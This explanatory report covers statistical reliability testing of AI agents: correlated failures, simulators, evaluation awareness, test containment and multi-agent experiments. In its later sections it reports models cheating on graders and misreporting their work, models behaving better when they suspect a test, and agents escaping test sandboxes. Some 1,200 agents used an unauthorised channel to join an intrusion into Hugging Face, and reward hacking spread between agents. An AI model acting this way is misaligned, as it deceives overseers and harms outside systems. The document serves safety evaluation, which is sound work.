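The formula describes the precision of an average, so applying it to a clean test is an approximation. Testers also can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because there are no failures to compare, so they have to use earlier tests that had failures. If they guessed 0.1 when the true value was 0.5, they would think the same million runs were worth about 92,000.

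### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark published in November 2026, tests whether models can answer questions correctly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 136 sets of four similar questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They put each question to 18 models six times and used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in all.

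| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than seven percentage points on a single try but by 29 when every answer has to be right. The second figure would be more useful to an organisation choosing between them for a task that an agent repeats all day.

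If errors were independent, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only 70% of sets. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 92.4% of sets because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. This clustering makes long runs of success more likely and repeated tests less informative.

On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. A tester can find the consistent failures with one try per question. Intermittent failures are harder to catch because an agent can pass the test and fail later.

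Changing a question slightly provided much more new information than ρ = 0.5 would imply. Among the 12 best models, ρ for the four questions in a set was between 0.09 and 0.20. If 100 variants of each scenario also had a ρ of 0.2, a million runs would be worth about 48,000 independent ones.

Longer reasoning improved consistency. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers in a set right 35% of the time at low effort and 68% of the time at maximum effort. A company that reduces an agent's reasoning to save money should therefore repeat its reliability tests, even though the model is the same.

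These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Human volunteers answered 91% of the original questions in the final sets correctly, which is worse than the best models did on a single try, but nobody tested how consistent the volunteers were. The models worked without tools, so the results do not show how often a complete agent would fail.

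### Copies that fail together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each fails on one day in 1,000. On average, one copy fails each day, which a small repair team could handle. If the failures are independent, ten copies will fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years.

Now suppose that each copy is just as reliable as before, but a tenth of its failures come from a cause that hits every copy at once, such as a bad update. That cause occurs on one day in 10,000, so the whole fleet fails together about once in 27 years.

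A trial would probably not reveal the difference, because the chance of seeing the shared failure in a year is less than 4%. Running more copies would help if the cause is an unusual input that each copy might receive at a different time, but not if it is a date, an update or a data feed, because 1,000 copies running for one day test that day's shared conditions only once. To show with 95% confidence that the whole fleet fails less often than once every 27 years on average, the company would need about 82 years without a shared failure.

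Splitting the fleet between two models makes partial failures more common but complete failures very rare. If each model has its own shared cause of failure, one half of the fleet or the other will fail about once in 14 years, but both halves will fail on the same day only about once in 270,000 years.

However, that calculation assumes the two models fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain why even separately written programs may not. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same thing happened in Humanity's First Exam, where 15 of the 18 models got one spatial reasoning question wrong, although they did well on the three similar questions in its set.

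### Ways to need fewer trials

Testers can search for hard cases instead of waiting for them to turn up, for example by attacking the agent themselves or using a program that changes a scenario until something goes wrong. Finding a failure shows that a fault exists, but not how often it will cause failures in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that such searches can find cases too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss real dangers when aimed at the wrong place.

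A search that finds no failures is reassuring only if the testers knew where to look, and human intuition may be a poor guide to where models fail. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on questions about images, while the models did the reverse. An engineer who finds a pressure gauge easy to read might not think to test whether the agent can read it.

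In importance sampling, testers run dangerous conditions more often than they occur naturally, then correct for this when they calculate the failure rate. Suppose severe storms occur on one night in 1,000, and an agent fails on 1% of stormy nights and never on other nights. Ordinary testing would produce about one failure in 100,000 nights, while a test of 1,000 stormy nights would produce about ten. Multiplying the 1% failure rate by the one-in-1,000 chance of a storm gives the overall rate of one in 100,000.

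This works only if testers know how often storms occur and have included every important kind of failure. If the agent also fails on one calm night in 50,000, its overall failure rate is three times the test's estimate.

Jones and colleagues developed a method that extrapolates from the worst cases in a small test. They estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful response, either by repeating the query many times or by reading the model's probabilities. They then use the pattern among the ten most dangerous queries to predict how dangerous the worst query in a larger set would be.

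For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces a harmful response 0.1% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −3 and −2, so the second is two-thirds of the first. The method assumes that the logarithm keeps shrinking by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Queries | Logarithm | Chance of harm from the worst query |
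|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a model which looked safe in a small test will probably fail in wide use, but not to certify that a fleet will fail less than once a year.

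The method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries and that the pattern continues beyond the range of the test. Jones and colleagues checked the method for up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, but the fleet would make 3,650 times as many decisions in a year as there are trials in a million-trial test. Attackers may also change their approach once they learn how a model behaves. If no scenario produces a failure in 100 runs, there is no pattern to extend.

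Evidence from earlier systems can add to a test, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it adds less than developers might hope. If a company has used the same method to build ten agents, and all ten met their reliability target, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next agent an 11/12 chance, or 92%, of meeting its target. The remaining 8% chance of missing it is far too high for a dangerous service. Even this estimate assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

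A conclusion about safety can also depend almost entirely on a strong prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a program that needs an even chance of running a million hours without failure but will be tested for only 1,000. The test adds so little evidence that its owner must already believe the program has roughly that chance before testing begins. A safety argument that depends on earlier experience should therefore explain where that confidence comes from.

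The most useful approach for many services is to limit the damage one failure can do. Suppose a simple device blocks 999 out of 1,000 dangerous commands. The fleet's agents can then issue a dangerous command 1,000 times as often without exceeding one serious failure a year, and the company needs 11 million clean trials instead of 11 billion. It would also need about 3,000 tests of the device, all successful, to support the claim that it blocks that share of dangerous commands.

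This assumes that the agent and the device fail independently. If the bad data that misleads the agent also makes the device fail in 1% of cases, the company needs about 120 million trials. The problem was much worse in Xia's simulated grid, because the same corrupted data misled both the agent and the check.

Seat belts and airbags already limit the harm from car crashes. Responding to the RAND study, Bishop (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that they stop many crashes from becoming fatal. Bishop suggested measuring crashes instead of deaths, which would take about a million miles, or one year for 100 cars. However, driverless cars could crash less often but in more dangerous ways, so testers would still have to check how severe the crashes were.

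### What driverless taxis later showed

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports about three crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance, 95% fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An independent study of about 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

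This is strong evidence that the taxis cause fewer injuries, and it supports Bishop's advice to measure events more common than deaths. The evidence on deaths is still weak, even though the distance is almost the same as RAND's 275 million miles. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would not quite show with 95% confidence that the taxis do at least as well. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

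The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo combines them because the total for each version would be too small to support firm conclusions. Bryan Reimer of MIT cautions in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the current system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. A large improvement across all versions is still informative, but it can hide a new fault in the latest version.

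Widespread use also revealed specific faults. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges) reports that Waymo has recalled its software over cars that drove into flooded roads, behaved wrongly around stopped school buses, or hit chains and gates at low speed. In June 2026, Waymo kept nearly 4,000 cars off freeways after 13 incidents involving construction zones in April and May (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*).

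Waymo made changes and gradually brought freeway rides back from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered the same closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. The cars had similar driving systems and met the same closure, so one flaw could easily have affected all three. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November, the state's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

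Waymo's injury comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. Its excellent record on surface streets was therefore weak evidence of how its cars would perform in freeway construction zones.

The rule of three also gives the time needed to check a repair. If Waymo drove as much on freeways as it had in the spring, two weeks without an incident would show that the rate had fallen, but showing a tenfold reduction would take more than four and a half months. Freeway rides had been back for just over three months when the three cars entered the closure.

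## Simulators and test environments

Running an agent through millions of trials is practical only in simulation. Those trials are evidence about real use only if the simulated service resembles the real one and the agent behaves the same way in both. Engineers can check the resemblance by using the simulator to predict the results of a small live trial. Checking the agent's behavior is harder, because recent models often identify their situation as a possible test, and some then behave differently. Testing also carries risks, because agents under test acted on real systems outside the test in several incidents in 2026.

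### What a test environment contains

Suppose a water company wants an agent to lower the pressure at a pumping station overnight, which reduces leaks. The test environment needs a model of the service, and a very simple one will do here. Engineers often express water pressure as the height in metres of the column of water it could support. If the pump supplies *P* metres, houses on a hill 20 metres above it receive

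*P* − 20 − *kQ*²

where *Q* is the flow in litres per second and *k* measures friction in the pipes. Let *k* be 0.02. On an ordinary night the flow is 10, so friction takes away 2 metres. If firefighters open a hydrant and the flow rises to 30, friction takes away 18.

The agent never sees this formula. It works through tools with the same names, data formats, delays and error messages as the real ones. Other actors send it messages, such as a supervisor who takes 20 minutes to reply. The testers also script faults, such as a hydrant opening at 2 a.m. or a gauge freezing at its last reading. We can assume the company requires at least 10 metres at the hill. An agent that set the pump to 45 metres would pass every night if the hydrant stayed closed, because the hill would get 23 metres, but it would fail with the hydrant open, because the hill would get only 7.

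The environment keeps a hidden record of the true pressure everywhere, including places with no gauge. Xia's simulated power grid also separated the true network from the operator's picture of it. Testers use the pressure record to score the consequences, such as how many homes lost water and for how long, rather than relying on the agent's report, which can be false. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) looked at runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The grader at first seemed wrong because the model's account of its work was so convincing, but the model had said its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code.

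Some qualities, such as whether a handover note is clear, have no such record, so testers often ask another language model to judge them. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) cites research which found that such judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time but had biases, including towards longer answers and answers they had written themselves.

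Test designers also have to choose which situations to include. Tuan and Sanyal generate scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules. Each rule produces at least one case where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should detect a violation. A rule with a numerical threshold, such as a $10,000 limit for reporting cash transactions, also produces cases just above and just below it. In a pilot covering finance, insurance and healthcare, these scenarios covered 48.3% of regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around imagined types of user. The method's advantage over asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A list of rules also would not lead designers to test how an agent handles a frozen gauge.

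### Four kinds of environment

| Environment | Cost | Realism | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated tools: software imitates each tool's replies | Low | Each reply looks right by itself | Physical effects that nobody programmed |
| Digital twin of the real system | High to build and maintain, low per run | Good in conditions that engineers have measured | Errors in the records, and conditions outside the data |
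| Hardware in the loop: real controllers, simulated service | High, and runs in real time | Real delays and device faults | The rest of the network and the people in it |
| Replayed records: the agent receives past data in order | Low once the data is clean | Genuine data, with its gaps and mistakes | What would have happened if the agent had acted differently |

Emulated tools are the quickest to build, especially if a language model writes the replies. But those replies might be inconsistent, giving a pressure of 30 metres and then 45 a minute later with nothing to explain the rise. This makes emulated tools a poor way to check whether an agent's decisions are physically safe, though they work well for checking whether it follows instructions, respects its permissions and asks for approval.

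A digital twin calculates the effect of each action, but its accuracy depends on its measurements. Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal that a valve controller ignores a command sent too soon after the last one. These tests run in real time, so simulating 1,000 eight-hour nights on one set of equipment takes 333 days.

Replayed records quickly diverge from the agent's choices. If the agent makes the same decision as the original operator 95% of the time, only 36% of runs will still match the record after 20 decisions. Once a run diverges, the record no longer shows the results of the agent's choices. For example, the operator kept the pump at 60 metres, so the record can't show what the hill would have received at 50. Replays are therefore best for judging single decisions, or for testing whether an agent can read real data at all.

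Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A simulated check found the fault, but would have missed it with only unaccented names.

A company would probably use all four, running thousands of tests on emulated tools and the twin, and a few dozen on real equipment. If the same scenario gives different results on the twin and the equipment, engineers have found an error in one of them before any customer is affected.

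### The conflict between scale and fidelity

Testing many agents together is even harder. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced a call offering researchers up to $10 million for work on the problem, with support from Google.org (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The call has four priorities: test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and oversight.

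Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* lists five properties that the funders want:

- **Scale:** a realistic number of agents, with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge.
- **Fidelity:** the behaviour of the most advanced agents, instead of a coarse abstraction of it.
- **External validity:** a principled account of when people should and should not trust the simulation's conclusions.
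- **Security:** a way to study dangerous group behaviour without letting it escape.
- **Reproducibility:** results that other researchers can repeat and compare.

The first two conflict because advanced models are expensive to run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. A step that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 200 therefore costs two cents. If 1,000 agents each take 200 steps a day for a simulated month, one run costs $120,000. Twenty runs, to see how much the outcome varies, cost $2.4 million, which is more than the $1 million limit on the call's larger grants.

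The foundation suggests using smaller models trained to imitate the advanced ones. At a fiftieth of the price, the same 20 runs would cost $48,000. But a small model that copies ordinary behaviour well may still copy rare behaviour badly, and the rare behaviour is often the reason for the study. Researchers can afford to compare the two versions in groups of ten agents, but versions that behave alike at that size could still differ in groups of 1,000.

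External validity may be the hardest of the five. The funders want methods that use data from real deployments, but according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most agents that work together today belong to a single owner. Little real data yet exists on the mixed populations the call is about. Companies can join projects as partners but cannot lead them, so a university that wants to simulate a market or a grid will need a partner willing to share its records.

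The deadline was 8 August, and the funders planned to tell applicants their decisions in autumn 2026. Even if all $10 million went to test environments, it would pay for only ten projects of the largest size.

### Testing the simulator

The water company can check how far the simulator's results hold in real use by running a small live trial and comparing the results with the simulator's predictions. It should record the predictions and set the largest acceptable error, say 2 metres, before the trial, so that nobody can adjust the simulator to match the results and then treat the match as evidence of its accuracy.

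For the trial, engineers keep the pump at a safe 60 metres and partly open a hydrant, which doubles the night-time flow. The engineers do not know that the old pipes are rougher than the records suggest, and that the true *k* is 0.03 instead of 0.02. The table shows the pressure on the hill.

| Flow (litres per second) | Simulator's prediction | True pressure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, an ordinary night | 38 m | 37 m | 1 m |
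| 20, hydrant partly open | 32 m | 28 m | 4 m |
| 30, hydrant fully open | 22 m | 13 m | 9 m |

The simulator would pass even a year of comparisons if the company used only ordinary nights. The partly open hydrant reveals the fault: friction took 12 metres at a flow of 20, so *k* must be 12/400, or 0.03. With the old value, the simulator would have let the agent lower the pump to 48 metres, leaving the hill with 1 metre of pressure during a fire. With the correct value, the lowest safe setting is 57 metres.

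The new limit still depends on a calculation for a flow that nobody has measured, so the engineers should open the hydrant fully before they rely on the limit. They also need new data to check the repaired simulator, since a model fitted to one night's measurements will naturally match that night.

The company has to test its predictions about the agent as well as the pipes. Suppose the agent asked for help on 5% of simulated nights, but asks on 12 of 60 live nights, with a person approving each setting. If the simulator were right, a result that high would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 such 60-night trials. The cause may be that the real maintenance notes are full of abbreviations and contradictions that the simulated ones lack. Asking too often is fairly harmless, but it means the agent behaved differently in live operation than in simulation, so the simulator's estimates of rarer and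 more dangerous behaviour also deserve less trust.

Sixty nights without an accident would rule out only accident rates above 5%. Evidence about rarer accidents has to come from the simulator, and the trial supports the simulator's results only in conditions like the trial's. The company should therefore publish the results with the conditions they apply to. For example, the results might apply to this station, this version of the agent, pump settings of 57 to 60 metres and flows that engineers have checked. They would not apply to frozen pipes, two faults at once, or nights when a neighbouring station has its own agent.

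### Evaluation awareness

Even a simulator that reproduces a pipe network perfectly can give misleading results if the agent recognises that it is in a simulation. Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition that it may be in a test. Clues could include round numbers, a file with "test" in its name, or a night when everything fails at once. If the agent behaves better when it suspects a test, it will look safer than it is.

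In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

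The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not whether it concluded that it was or acted differently as a result. Suppose a model fails in 1% of test runs and considers that it may be in a test in 96% of them. If the suspicion makes no difference, the model should fail in about 1% of similar cases in real use. If it fails only when it has no suspicion, all the failures come from the other 4% of runs, and it fails in 25% of those. A hospital or utility can't tell from the 96% figure which of these models it is buying.

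In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's published safety assessment of Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored how strongly the model's awareness of being tested was connected to something it did. The judge linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic accepts that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

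That gap makes good results hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports less sandbox-breaking behaviour in Mythos 5.2 (a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach). But according to cheema, Anthropic's investigations also found Mythos 5.2 more aware of its situation than the company's other recent models. The improvement could reflect better training, greater awareness of being tested or both. AISI and Anthropic have disagreed over which explanation applies to newer models that behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

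An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing only what the model believes about the situation. peralice did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In an environment built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Starting the instructions with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

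peralice also found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the benchmark's other environments, but did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. That is what one would expect if the model had learned to recognise traps. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so it is good evidence that awareness can change behaviour and poor evidence of how much it does so in general.

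Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, all from long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was for. For instance, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning it would respect in real use.

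Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them worse. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which both reveals the test and hints at its purpose. If so, what a model thinks the testers want would matter more than how often it suspects a test.

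Changing supplier would not remove the problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers can remove some clues by using genuine records, with their spelling mistakes and missing readings, and by starting a scenario partway through a real night's log so that everything the agent has read so far is authentic. Other clues are harder to remove. If a main bursts at the real station one night in 300, an agent that meets a burst every other night has reason to suspect a test. To include 50 bursts at the natural rate, the company would have to simulate 15,000 nights. Importance sampling needs fewer simulated nights because it makes dangerous ones common, so the most efficient test for rare failures may also be the easiest to recognise.

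The water company can measure how much the agent's remaining suspicion of being tested affects its decisions. It can run matched scenarios with and without a statement that they are tests, as peralice did, and vary the stated purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the agent's decisions barely change, its suspicion matters less, even if it suspects a test 96% of the time. The company can also compare the agent's simulated decisions with similar ones in real use, a difference OpenAI has begun to track directly.

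Some checks, such as the internal readings behind Anthropic's 43%, need access that a customer doesn't have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as a developer's employees, partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because many risks depend on the controls around a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become such an evaluator. Still, a utility that can see only an agent's output has to trust the developer about the rest.

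### Keeping the test contained

A more realistic test can also be more dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in cybersecurity tests because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes separate incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

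Telling an agent that nothing is real is a poor safety measure and can make matters worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned that the people affected were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. The paper recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any failure in a simulator as play-acting.

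UK AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after its incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, with monitoring during each run, tighter limits on internet access, and a review of how it designs the tests. Monitoring during the run matters because searching the records afterwards can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident, which the company found in August. A much wider search then found no others as severe.

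Australia's government published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November 2026. It covers cybersecurity tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to:

1. Work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
2. Limit permissions and issue short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke.
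3. Rehearse emergency shutdown, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop the test.
4. Fix weaknesses and use the lessons from incidents in later tests.

The guidance does not cover live services and was written mainly with hackers' tools in mind, but a water company could follow the same four steps. The greatest danger for the company is that a test command reaches a real pump. The test environment should have no network connection to the control system, and its passwords should work nowhere else. Before starting the agent, engineers should try to send a command from the test environment to the real station and confirm that it fails.

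## Experiments with many interacting agents

A group of agents can fail even if every member has passed its own tests, so researchers also have to test whole groups. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, cheating spread between agents through a shared record of their work, teams missed dangers that a single agent would have dealt with, and agents competing for limited capacity overloaded it more often than if they had decided by coin flip. The results vary too much between models and tasks to predict failure rates in a hospital or a power grid, but they are a good guide to what researchers should test there.

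### Why tests of single agents do not add up

Suppose four agents handle a water company's chemical order in turn, and each does its part correctly 99% of the time in tests. If their errors were independent, we could calculate, without testing the whole chain, that it would work 96% of the time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six kinds of failure that this calculation leaves out, even when one organisation controls every agent. The table uses their hypothetical examples.

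| Failure | Example | Why tests of each agent could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, and other agents buy materials, reorganise the factory and book trucks to match | The later agents work correctly from the number they receive |
| Miscommunication | A grid agent calls a fragile substation "stable", a publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes another blackout | Each uses the word correctly for its own field |
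| Shared weaknesses | Five fraud detectors built on one model all miss the same new scheme | Their agreement looks like confirmation |
| Conformity | One agent on a planning panel favours social-media advertising and the others drop better ideas | Alone, the others might have suggested those ideas |
| Failure to anticipate other agents | One agent orders large stocks of a games console while another raises its price by 250% | Either decision could make sense by itself |
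| Conflicting aims | One agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so another splits its orders into lots of $9,999 | Each meets its own target |

Shared weaknesses and conformity can look the same from outside, because both leave most of the group wrong. An experiment can separate them by recording each agent's answer before it sees the others'. If eight of ten agents are wrong at the start, they share a weakness, and mixing models may help. If two are wrong at the start and eight at the end, the error has spread, and keeping answers private for longer may help more.

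### How to design a group experiment

Suppose a water company has 12 pumping stations, each with its own agent, on a main that can supply six pumps at a time. Every 15 minutes each agent decides whether to pump. If more than six do, the pressure drops everywhere. A sound experiment would have these steps:

1. Choose measures of the group's performance, such as how often the main is overloaded and how many homes lose pressure. Record whether any agent noticed the problem and what it did.
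2. Set baselines for comparison.
3. Change one feature at a time: the number of agents, the mix of models, who can talk to whom, what each agent is rewarded for, what it remembers, or how long the run lasts.
4. Repeat whole runs from the same starting point.
5. Give one agent a false reading, then measure how far the damage spreads and how long a supervisor takes to find the cause.
6. Repeat the experiment with larger groups.

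The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. If every agent flipped a coin, the main would be overloaded 39% of the time. A fixed timetable that assigns six stations to each slot would never overload it. Agents that overload the main 20% of the time therefore do better than chance, but the company should still use the timetable. Letting one agent run all 12 stations would show how much of the problem comes from dividing the work.

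The agents in a run influence one another, so each run counts as only one trial under the rule of three, whether it has 12 agents or 1,200.

Testers also have to check that agents communicate only through the channels they were given. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up tasks. About 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who treated the results as 1,200 separate tests would have badly misjudged what one agent could do. Törnberg proposes giving matched groups of agents different rules and comparing the results, which would help a utility choose between, say, a shared message board and a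 single coordinator.

### How to look for thresholds

Testers can double the size of the group repeatedly, keeping the capacity per agent constant, and add more runs around any size where the results change sharply. Small groups can hide a danger that comes from agents making similar decisions. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the formula. If *N* agents each request one unit of a resource with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the variance of total demand is

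*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets has the same form as the design effect for repeated test runs. It grows with the number of agents, so a correlation too weak to matter among four agents can dominate among 1,000. In the table, each agent makes a request half the time, and the system can serve 60% of the agents at once. In the last column, a shared influence, such as a weather forecast, shifts all the agents' decisions slightly in the same direction.

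| Agents | Overloads if decisions are independent | Overloads if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | 1.8% | about 20% |
| 1,000 | practically never | about 19% |

Independent agents become safer in larger groups because their choices average out, but agents that are even slightly similar gain little safety this way. A tester with ten agents could easily overlook the difference between 17% and 22%. The tester would get an earlier warning by estimating ρ from the agents' decisions and calculating what it implies for 1,000 agents, though ρ might change in a larger group.

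Experiments with language models suggest that there is no single dangerous group size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied models playing a simple coordination game and found that group size had non-linear effects that varied by model. Interaction could amplify a model's bias, override it or create a new one. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's pull stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the models' own leanings tended to matter less. A group of 500 may therefore be somewhat more likely than a group of 20 to settle on a view that its members would not have chosen alone.

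### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In many of the experiments, agents could first open a file of their teammates' earlier work, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted each submission.

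These results come from several of the experiments and from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Other agents can learn from a cheat in the record that a method works and, if the cheat was accepted, that the system allows it. Apparent permission increased cheating even when there was no cheat to copy. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated with an empty record, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A further experiment showed that the sentence, rather than teamwork itself, explained why a third of the agents in Vaid's first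 team experiment cheated before they had seen any teammate's work.

Group size alone did not lead agents to cheat. In teams of 256 with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and no work was labelled accepted. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

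Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests that letting honest agents reverse an acceptance may help. Nobody has tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it spreading.

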